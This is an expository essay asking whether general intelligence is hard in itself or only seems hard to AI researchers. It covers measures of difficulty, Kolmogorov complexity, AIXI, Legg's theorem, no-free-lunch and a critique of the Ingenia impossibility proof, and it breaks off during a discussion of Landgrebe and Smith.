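# Is general intelligence hard in itself, or does it only seem hard to the people trying to build it?

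## The argument and the meanings of "hard"

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. People have it to a considerable degree. Someone who has never seen a spreadsheet, a canoe or a tax form can usually make some progress with each after a while, even though human evolution did not prepare people for tasks like filling in tax forms. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried since the 1950s to build machines with the same ability, and they have often called this one of the hardest problems there is.

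The people trying to build general intelligence may be right that it is hard. But they also prize their own intelligence and have spent decades failing to reproduce it, which gives them reasons to think the problem is hard whatever its actual difficulty. The suspicion that this biases them is difficult to assess, partly because "hard" has several meanings, and general intelligence could be hard in one sense and easy in another.

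### Skill and intelligence

A machine that plays chess better than any person is highly skilled but may have no general intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it can learn a wider range of tasks, if those tasks differ more from anything it has met before, and if it needs less built-in knowledge and practice to learn them.

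He looked past skill because developers can give a program skill by writing in knowledge by hand or supplying more training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores an enormous number of game situations, each with a good move, and answers any new situation with the move for the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table would play any video game well but be useless for anything else. A less artificial case is OpenAI Five, a program that OpenAI built to play the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also only play a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

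Human generality has limits too. Chollet compared it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, which is far more than life on the savanna required, but would die at once on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is similarly broad, but most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, and nobody is very good at planning decades ahead.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, drew the stronger conclusion from such limits that people are not general intelligences. He reserved "general" for an agent that can learn anything any other agent can learn. This matters for the question of difficulty because no known agent meets his definition, so the human brain doesn't prove that such an agent can exist. Under the weaker and more usual definition, an agent only needs to handle a very wide range of tasks, and billions of people already do.

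### Hard for whom?

Absolute difficulty is fixed by the problem itself, regardless of who attempts it or how. Relative difficulty depends on the solver's abilities, tools and resources. When people call a task easy or hard, they are usually describing its relative difficulty, though it rarely sounds that way. As Yampolskiy pointed out, people call walking and understanding speech easy because these come naturally to them, and call playing Go and the violin hard because they take talent and effort.

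When people are shown a small number of dots and asked for the shortest tour that visits them all, they quickly come close to the best answer, apparently by eye. They do far worse when asked for the longest tour of the same dots. According to research that Chollet cited, they then do worse than a very crude rule, which is to always go to the farthest remaining dot. People have a knack for finding short paths but not long ones, presumably because their ancestors needed short routes home.

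Yampolskiy quoted a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose that a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, yet LeCun was sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other children, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the scene. But for a learning program that makes no assumptions about which inputs are neighbours, the scrambled nerve would be no harder than the normal one, though the program might do badly with both. The difficulty of learning to see through a scrambled nerve therefore depends on the learner.

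General intelligence may well have some absolute difficulty. If every generally intelligent program must exceed a certain length or perform a certain amount of computation, no clever design can avoid that requirement. But a researcher who looks back on a career and calls the problem very hard is describing how hard it was for people with particular training, computers and funding.

### Four measures of difficulty

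It helps to split difficulty further, by asking what there is a lot of when something is hard.

Description length is the size of the shortest program that does the job. Here the job is learning, so the program is the learner before it has learned anything. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested starting with a comparatively simple machine and letting experience make it more elaborate. Such a machine could have a short description and still become very complicated.

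General intelligence could be hard in three senses. Finding a working design could take a lot of trial and error, whether by evolution, people or machines. Training and running that design, once somebody has it, could take a lot of computation and data. And human researchers might need many new ideas before a design works.

A combination lock with six dials is very hard by one measure, the amount of search it requires, and easy by the other three. A thief who doesn't know the combination faces a million possibilities and will need about half a million attempts on average, which at three seconds each would take about seventeen days without sleep. But the combination takes only six digits to describe, the owner can open the lock in a few seconds, and the thief's method requires patience but no ideas.

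Now suppose that the lock is poorly made, and each dial gives slightly when it reaches the right digit. A thief who notices this can set the dials one at a time and will need at most sixty attempts. This one idea replaces half a million trials. Search can also replace insight, as it would for the engineers Turing allowed for in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), who build a working machine by largely experimental methods and cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates.

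Perfect chess, by contrast, is hard only because of the computation it requires. A program that plays out every possible continuation to the end of the game and then picks the best move would fit on a page or two, and a competent student could write it in an afternoon. Finding the program takes little search or insight, but no computer could finish calculating its first move.

General intelligence might resemble the lock, with a short program that takes little computation to run but that evolution took an immense time to stumble on. Researchers who had struggled with it for decades would then be right that it was hard to find, but wrong if they inferred that it must be intricate. They could easily make that mistake. Someone who has worked on the problem for thirty years knows from experience that it takes more ideas than she has had so far. She has no such experience of how long the program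 is or how much computation a good design would need, so her estimates of those are mostly guesses based on being stuck.

### The self-regard argument

The self-regard argument is the claim that researchers judge general intelligence hard because that judgement flatters or protects them, so that the judgement is weak evidence. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. AI researchers value intelligence highly, and they possess a good deal of it.
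2. For decades they tried to build general intelligence and failed.
3. Believing that general intelligence is extremely hard protects their standing, because it makes their own minds more remarkable and their failure less embarrassing.
4. So they would call general intelligence hard even if it were not.
5. Their calling it hard is therefore weak evidence that it is.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, an argument that a belief comes from a source that does not track the truth. Even when such an argument succeeds, it removes support for the belief without showing that the belief is false. A father may think his daughter is the best violinist in her school purely because she is his daughter, and he may still be right. So the self-regard argument cannot show that general intelligence is easy. At most, it gives people a reason to look for better evidence.

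Few would dispute that researchers value intelligence. The premise about failure held for most of the field's history: in 2019 Chollet could still describe AI systems as brittle, data-hungry and unable to turn to new tasks without a lot of help from their makers. The systems he had in view are long out of date, and to the extent that machines have since become more general, researchers have less failure to excuse. (They do acquire a new reason to call the problem hard, since success is more impressive that way.)

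The claim about motives is shakier, because researchers also have motives that pull the other way. Anyone raising money or recruiting students gains from the belief that success is near. Most people who thought the problem hopeless worked on something else, so the field consists largely of people who at some point considered it tractable. Which of these pressures is stronger is an empirical question.

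The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. People can have a motive to believe something and still respond to evidence. Researchers' saying that general intelligence is hard is no evidence if they would say so just as readily were it easy, but it is still some evidence if they are only somewhat too ready to say it.

Failure gives researchers a motive for calling the problem hard, but it is also evidence that the problem is hard. If a large group of able people tried for decades to do something and could not, that would suggest it requires substantial insight, even if none of them had ever voiced an opinion. The self-regard argument is a reason to discount researchers' opinions, but not their track record. That record measures only relative difficulty, meaning how hard the problem was for those people with those computers.

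It can be hard to tell whether critics of AI are being vain or making a fair point. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that this was not thinking. A believer in the self-regard argument will think they were guarding their territory. Chollet had an explanation that doesn't involve vanity. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and one can fairly infer intelligence from the skill. The machine reached the same skill by another route, so the inference fails for it. This seems correct as far as it goes, and it means that the critics had a good reason available, but it doesn't show that this was their actual reason, and some of them may have been moved by vanity as well.

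### Turing on intellectuals

The closest early precedents for the self-regard argument are in Turing's writings. In a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society about a computer he was helping to design, he divided its future staff into masters, who would plan its instructions, and servants, who would feed it cards. He expected the machine to take over both jobs in time, but warned that the masters might refuse to let this happen and might surround their work with mystery and make excuses in "well chosen gibberish". The masters were about the closest thing to AI researchers in 1947. But Turing was imagining people who mislead others to protect their jobs, whereas the self-regard argument concerns what researchers sincerely believe.

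Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, written for the National Physical Laboratory, listed five objections to the idea of intelligent machines. The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. Turing thought this was as common among intellectuals as among other people, and added that intellectuals "have more to lose". He called the objection purely emotional and saw little point in refuting it, though he supposed that producing the machines would have some effect.

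Two years later Turing went a little further and described what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He wrote that people like to believe humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and like it best if that superiority is necessary, since then nobody can take it away. He now expected the feeling to be especially strong in intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. He thought the objection didn't need refuting and recommended consolation instead. In the 1951 talk, he predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since just trying to keep up with the machines would give them plenty to do. That remark is about resistance to building the machines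 and has no bearing on how difficult they are to build.

None of these passages contains the self-regard argument. Turing was speaking of intellectuals in general and whether machines could think at all, not of AI researchers or degrees of difficulty. In 1950 there was no field of AI with decades of failure to explain away. His remark needs some adjustment to apply to AI researchers, because the "heads in the sand" feeling did not put them off. One can replace "impossible" with "very hard", since a researcher who accepts that machines can think may still enjoy the thought that thinking is rare and difficult to produce. This is plausible psychology, but it needs its own evidence, and Turing supplied none.

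Turing did offer a rival explanation. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each good for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that machines are like that by nature. An AI researcher who has watched every program of the past thirty years fail outside its speciality could make the same mistake without being vain.

### What different kinds of evidence could show

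The researchers' judgment is open to doubt on either account, so other evidence matters more, and each kind bears on different measures of difficulty. Mathematics is the main place to look for evidence of absolute difficulty. A proof could set a minimum length, or a minimum amount of computation, for any program with a given breadth of ability, and that minimum would apply to every solver, including evolution. The proof would not show how many ideas people need to build such a program.

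The human brain is a working example of general intelligence. The size of the genome could put an upper limit on how long a description general intelligence needs, and the brain's demands could put one on the resources it needs. The time evolution took is evidence about how much search is needed to find it, but observers exist only where that search succeeded, so the time it took here may be unrepresentative. The history of AI systems is the best source on the resources and insights needed, because one can add up the computation and ideas that went into working systems. Those totals are upper limits for whatever those systems can do, since an untried approach might need less. Other problems that long went unsolved can help us judge how much weight to give decades of failure.

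Psychological experiments could test whether, and by how much, people overrate the difficulty of things they prize or have failed at, but they would not measure the difficulty of general intelligence. The self-regard argument is about AI researchers, and their past forecasts come closer to testing it. If researchers overestimate the difficulty of the problem, machines should have reached milestones earlier than they predicted. If machines mostly reached them later, then either researchers do not have this bias or a stronger influence has made their forecasts too optimistic.

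## What mathematics says about how complex an intelligent program must be

Mathematicians have an exact version of description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. Consider two strings of a million digits that begin like this:

- 01010101010101010101…
- 01101000101110011101…

A one-line program can print a million alternating binary digits by writing "01" half a million times. If the digits instead record a million coin tosses, almost certainly every program that prints them is nearly as long as the string itself. Most strings are like the coin tosses, because there are too few short programs to print them all. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program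 that short.

The exact length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. An interpreter written in one language can run programs written in another, so changing languages adds at most the length of the interpreter.

No program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could check strings one after another and print the first whose complexity exceeded its own length. That is a contradiction, because a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

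A complex problem can be easy. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter imagined an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever an agent does, so doing nothing is a perfect strategy. They suggested that a problem is hard when even its simplest good solution is complex. By that standard, general intelligence is hard if the shortest generally intelligent program is long.

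### An ideal that fits on one line

A learner has to go beyond what it has seen. Legg and Hutter gave the example of a test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and it produces 58 when k is 5. People prefer 10 because "add two each time" is simpler.

In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a complete method of prediction. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program twenty bits longer than another counts for about a millionth as much. It predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions, and it drops each program as soon as the data contradict it. If the data come from any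 process that a computer could simulate, even a partly random one, the forecasts quickly approach the true probabilities, according to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). However, no computer can carry out the method, because the weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, a problem that *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses. A computer can approach the weights step by step, but not the predictions.

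Legg and Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. They took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
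- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at championship level, gets a very low score. It would earn nearly the maximum reward at chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly in almost all the others. Legg and Hutter argued that a crude program would score higher by keeping a table of which action had brought the best reward after each observation.

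No agent scores higher than AIXI, which Hutter had already defined. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains that AIXI considers everything it could do for the rest of its life and every way the world could respond. It weights those responses as Solomonoff did and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The formula for this also fits on one line. Hutter saw no reason why ideal rational behaviour should lack a simple description, since the rule z → z² + c generates endlessly detailed fractals. But he expected a model of human intelligence to be messy.

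AIXI is a good reply to the argument that intelligence must be intricate because its products are. But the formula is a definition, and a short definition can be useless as a guide to building what it defines. "Buy at the lowest price and sell at the highest" exactly describes ideal trading, but it doesn't tell a trader when to buy or sell. AIXI resembles the perfect chess program, except that the chess program would eventually finish and AIXI cannot run at all. Hutter described a version with limits on time and program length, which a computer could run in principle but which would still take far too long. A much rougher approximation did run, and it learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules.

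The Legg-Hutter score also depends on the choice of programming language. Switching to a language that adds a hundred bits hardly matters to a Kolmogorov complexity of a million bits, but it divides an environment's weight in the score by 2^100. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a theory relative to the chosen language. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds the objection that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the few others determine nearly the whole score. The formula therefore gives one precise meaning of general intelligence among many, and agents would be ranked differently under a different language.

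### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's method and AIXI are short to write down, but neither can be run as a program. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a real program could be both short and comparably powerful.

Legg considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He gave his predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so slow computers don't explain the limits he found.

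A predictor can be much simpler than the sequences it learns. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever. It makes about half a million mistakes during the coin tosses and none afterwards.

However, for every predictor there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. Each digit of that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier digits. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat is wrong every time on 101010… A better predictor would soon guess this sequence correctly, but the same procedure produces a different sequence on which it is always wrong.

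The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Some other predictor can learn the sequence, if only by containing the program that generates it. So no program, however clever its designers are, can meet Yampolskiy's strict definition of general intelligence, which requires the ability to learn anything that any other agent can learn.

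Legg's main theorem now takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose that a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits.
2. The sequence that defeats it must then have a complexity above n bits, or the predictor would have learned it.
3. But that sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
4. So the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n bits.

A program that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long. Legg also showed that roughly n bits are enough to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits. Nearly all of his predictor consists of one number, the count of programs up to n bits long that never stop producing digits. With this count, the predictor can run all the programs side by side, wait until that many have produced enough digits, and copy one that matches the sequence so far.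 So even where the theorem requires a long program, the program can have few working parts.

Legg then proved that beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, although such predictors exist. The argument resembles the one about computing Kolmogorov complexity. If such a proof existed, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but by the main theorem the predictor has no short description. For reasonable choices of axioms and language, Legg put the limit on the order of 1,000 bits, about as much information as a 125-character text message. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

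### What the theorem implies for human-level ability

This does not imply that a machine as capable as a person needs a very long program, as another result in the same paper shows. Legg described a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. The sequences that require long predictors therefore take an enormous amount of computation to generate. At 2^n steps, a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to reach the hundredth digit.

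People can't learn such sequences either. They also fail on many far easier ones. Hardly anyone shown the binary digits of the square root of 2, for example, would work out how to continue them. General intelligence in the ordinary sense requires much less than success on every sequence up to some complexity, so Legg's theorem doesn't set a minimum length for a generally intelligent program.

The short predictor is far too slow to use, though. After n digits it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which is more than four billion billion steps for a single guess by the thirtieth digit. Legg also pointed out that a program can run any predictor and output the opposite of each guess, and that flipping the digit adds almost no time. A predictor that has to answer quickly will therefore fail on some sequence that can be generated almost as quickly. This would matter against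 an opponent who had a copy of the predictor, but most events do not depend on what someone has predicted.

### No free lunch

Unlike Legg's argument, which is about the worst case, the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s are about the average. In the version for learning, every learning method has the same average performance on inputs it has not seen, if the average covers all possible functions from inputs to outputs and weights them equally.

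A small set of functions shows how this works. Each function assigns either sun or rain to each of three days, so there are eight possible functions. A learner sees the weather for Monday and Tuesday and has to guess Wednesday's. The table compares two methods of guessing.

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Guess the same as Tuesday | Guess the opposite of Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | sun | sun | right | wrong |
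| sun | sun | rain | wrong | right |
| sun | rain | sun | wrong | right |
| sun | rain | rain | right | wrong |
| rain | sun | sun | right | wrong |
| rain | sun | rain | wrong | right |
| rain | rain | sun | wrong | right |
| rain | rain | rain | right | wrong |

Each method is right for four of the eight functions, as any other method would be. Whatever the weather on Monday and Tuesday, exactly two functions fit it, one with sun on Wednesday and one with rain, so any guess is right for one of them.

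Real forecasters do better than this because real weather tends to persist. A learner can beat chance only if it has an inductive bias (assumptions that favor some patterns over others) that suits the world it is in. The theorem gives every possible world equal weight, and almost all of them are as patternless as coin tosses. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues this in detail. Real datasets compress a great deal, while data drawn uniformly from all the possibilities almost never compress. According to the same paper, neural networks designed for images have a bias toward simple patterns that is relevant even to tabular data unrelated to images.

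I think this answers the claim that the theorem shows general intelligence to be impossible or extremely hard. The worlds that bring every learner down to chance are ones in which people could not learn anything either. The theorem also doesn't imply that the necessary bias is complicated. Solomonoff's preference for short programs can be stated in one sentence, and with unlimited computation it suffices for any world that a computer could simulate. When computation is limited, more specific assumptions are likely to help, such as the one about neighbouring nerve fibres that the visual cortex relies on.

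The theorem does count against definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that claim true generality, as Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). No learner is best at every possible problem. But an agent can handle a very wide range of tasks even if it fails in all the worlds that have no pattern.

### Is generality relative?

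In the January 2026 preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar drew a more sweeping conclusion. He defined an AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, fast adaptation, transfer of learning from one task to another, and robustness to small changes. Whether an agent meets them depends on the family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how performance is scored, and the budget of computation, memory, data and time. Majumdar argued that without these, the statement that a system is an AGI is undefined, and predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors".

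His definition is careful, but some of his theorems prove less than his summary suggests. To show that generality depends on the distribution, he took one task that an agent does well and one that it does badly. The agent passes if only the first task comes up, and fails if only the second does. This is true, but it is equally true of physical fitness, as Chollet's example of Venus showed, and a distribution with only one task is a poor test of generality.

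Majumdar also claimed that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make an agent no longer count as an AGI. His proof covers only changes larger than the share of tasks that the agent may fail. Suppose an AGI may fail 5% of tasks and the agent currently fails 1%. It would still count as an AGI until about 4% of the tasks were replaced with ones it fails. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at the limit.

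Another of his theorems concerns an agent that must do well under every possible distribution of tasks. Its lowest average score is its score on its worst task, which follows immediately because one of the distributions contains only that task. This is a good reason not to define general intelligence as doing well under every distribution.

Majumdar also argued that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. His argument relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever. But his agents have to stay within a budget, so if the list of tasks is finite, one could in principle test an agent on every task. Even if the result held in full, it would make general intelligence hard to certify, but not necessarily hard to build.

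Majumdar's basic point, that generality is relative to a choice of tasks and resources, still stands. But I think difficulty can be absolute even so, because it only has to be independent of the solver. Once somebody has fixed the tasks, the passing score and the budget, the shortest program that passes has a definite length in a given language, whether evolution, a person or a machine is looking for it. "How hard is general intelligence?" has no single answer without those choices, and a forecaster of AGI can avoid the charge of making a category error by naming a test.

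How much the required complexity varies between reasonable choices of tasks is a separate question. Hunter-gatherers and accountants face very different distributions of tasks, but much the same brain learns both. A single design can therefore handle many of the collections of tasks that people actually face.

### Which measures of difficulty the results bear on

The theorems are mainly about description length, and they don't settle whether general intelligence is hard in itself. None of them rules out a short program with human-level ability, and Legg's short predictor suggests that, with unlimited computation, a short program could learn to predict more or less anything a person could. But a brain uses far less computation than that predictor, and a program with only as much computation as a brain may need to be much longer because it needs shortcuts. No known theorem gives the minimum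 length of such a program, although the size of the genome offers an upper limit on it.

Mathematical results show that the most general methods need more computing resources than is practical, or are impossible to run. The results give no useful minimum for the resources needed for the narrower generality that people have.

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, measured the difficulty of a task by the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find and verify an acceptable solution. If testing one combination of a six-dial lock counted as one step, trying all million would give a difficulty of about 20, since 2^20 is roughly a million. He stressed that difficulty makes no sense without a threshold for what is acceptable, and that a task can contain hints that shorten the search, as a badly made lock does. Nobody knows how difficult general intelligence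 is by this measure, though a claimed proof called the Ingenia theorem concerns how hard such a search would be.

We can learn almost nothing from the theorems about how much insight it takes to build an intelligent program. If Legg is right, researchers cannot expect to derive a very general learner from first principles and prove that it works, so some of their progress has to come from experiment. Researchers who prefer proofs could be frustrated for decades, while others could succeed quickly by experimenting.

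## Claimed proofs that general intelligence cannot be built

A proof that nobody can build general intelligence would make the self-regard argument irrelevant, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on what its believers stand to gain. Two groups of authors claim to have shown something close to this impossibility. One argues that learning to behave like a person would take an astronomical amount of computation. The other argues that no amount of computation would help, because nobody can obtain a mathematical model of human intelligence.

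### Learning to behave like a person

The claim about computation comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like program by machine learning and works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect a fair, error-free sample of how people behave in different situations, and can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will invent. Ingenia can also assume that a suitable program exists, because van Rooij and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation.

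They called Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning and defined it as follows:

- A situation s is a string of n binary digits, and a behaviour is a string of m binary digits.
- D is the distribution that the examples come from. It fixes how often each situation occurs and what people do in it.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s.
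- K is the length of the longest program that Ingenia can store.

Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn at random. The fraction on the right is the probability that a blind guess would do so, and ε(n) is a small margin. Ingenia needs to produce such a program only with some small probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as the length of situations, n, grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n³. If both equal 1/n and situations are a thousand digits long, Ingenia needs to succeed only once in a thousand attempts, with a program that beats guessing by a tenth of a percentage point.

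Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n doubles from 50 to 100, n² becomes four times as large, while 2^n becomes about a quadrillion times as large, so a method that needs 2^n steps soon becomes useless as n grows, however fast the computer.

### The proof

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and her co-authors used a standard technique called a reduction. They argued that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no fast method.

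In Perfect-vs-Chance, somebody supplies a source of examples, each consisting of n binary digits and a label that is either 0 or 1. They also supply a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of length k or less predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of length k or less, however slow, predicts labels correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

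The added term in the second case is tiny. If c is one half and the strings are 10,000 digits long, it is 1/2^100. So either a perfect program exists or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to determine which is true.

This is hard, even though perfection is very different from chance, because labels can look like coin tosses even when a short program produces them, much as an encrypted message looks like random letters to anyone without the key. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable. Like most results of this kind, his depends on widely believed but unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

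The reduction then goes like this:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a tractable method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and treat it as data about human behaviour. The strings are the situations, the labels are the behaviours, and K equals k.
3. Run Ingenia's method several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best.
4. If a perfect program exists, the best one should beat guessing by a clear margin. If none exists, it can't. The test therefore reveals which half of the promise is true.
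5. All of this is tractable, so it would be a tractable method for Perfect-vs-Chance. There is no such method, so Ingenia cannot have one for AI-by-Learning.

The paper calls this result the Ingenia theorem. It argues that real engineers have worse data than Ingenia, so their problem is at least as hard, and that it is therefore false to call artificial general intelligence inevitable in the foreseeable future. According to the paper, any system they build in the next few decades would be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. The paper applies the same argument to single abilities such as language and perception, and argues that engineers cannot get around it by building a mind piece by piece. It warns mainly that psychologists would mistake such systems for models of the human mind.

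### Where the proof fails

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found the error in the step that treats arbitrary data as human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. An instance of Perfect-vs-Chance may have no structure that a learner could use. Ingenia could therefore have a method that works well on people and fails on disguised ciphers, without contradiction.

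The proof does work if Ingenia's method has to succeed for every distribution, as the paper's appendix requires. But AI-by-Learning is then the problem of learning any pattern that a fast program can generate, which is not specific to people. The theorem shows that some of those patterns take too long to learn. As Guerzhoy noted, computer scientists have known this in broad terms since the 1980s.

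He also pointed out that the same proof would apply to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of these photographs" and conclude that no tractable method can learn to recognise the photographs. Programs learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also make intractable the even simpler task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

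The low standard that Ingenia has to meet shows the same flaw. Most of the possible strings in B presumably stand for gibberish or twitching, so a random guess is almost never human-like. If a person might shrug in one situation out of a hundred, a program that always shrugs beats guessing by nearly a percentage point. That satisfies the formula if the required margin is small enough, unless shrugs become drastically rarer as situations get more complicated. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that existing AI systems fail to meet even this standard, which is hard to believe if a program that only shrugs can meet it. The formal task is close to trivial for real human behaviour, so the difficulty in the theorem must come from other distributions.

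The distribution does have to meet one condition: a fast program must be able to generate the examples. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has treated this condition as significant. It excludes very little, because a fast program can label strings with a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run and practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has shown that human behaviour in general is anything like a hash function.

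Guerzhoy gave two answers to a possible defence of the proof, which is that people can carry out scrambling procedures too, so at least some human behaviour is unlearnable. First, people have little working memory and usually need pen and paper for long procedures, so learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down. Second, if the data leave it out, the task becomes unnatural. Nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but this is no obstacle to building an intelligent machine. He added that known procedures of this kind probably already exist as computer code, which a learner could have among its examples.

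A sound proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learner. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out learners whose assumptions suit the task, and the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet were built with assumptions that suited photographs. Guerzhoy allowed that nobody may ever find the assumptions that suit general intelligence, but nobody has proved this.

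This also undermines the claim that the real problem must be at least as hard as Ingenia's. Ingenia's task is easier in that the data are perfect, but harder in that it requires success on every distribution. Without knowing which difference matters more, one can't use the result as a lower limit on the difficulty of the real problem.

Their objection to the word "inevitable" is partly fair. They argued that anyone who calls success inevitable needs a tractable procedure that is certain to succeed, and Guerzhoy agreed that nobody has proved general intelligence inevitable. But people often succeed without that guarantee, as when a prospector finds gold without a method that always finds it.

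### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They defended this view again in October 2026, in a paper that answers two common objections (Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

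1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. To give a computer human intelligence, somebody therefore needs an adequate model of whatever produces human intelligence.
3. What produces it is a complex system, namely the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
4. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system.
5. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

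They define a complex system as one whose parts depend on one another and whose behaviour depends on context. Energy keeps flowing through it and it evolves, so there is no fixed set of states for a model to cover. They accept that partial models are possible, such as language models, which capture mostly correct grammar, but they deny that anyone can model the whole system.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one die rolled a million times and a million dice rolled once each will both average about 3.5.

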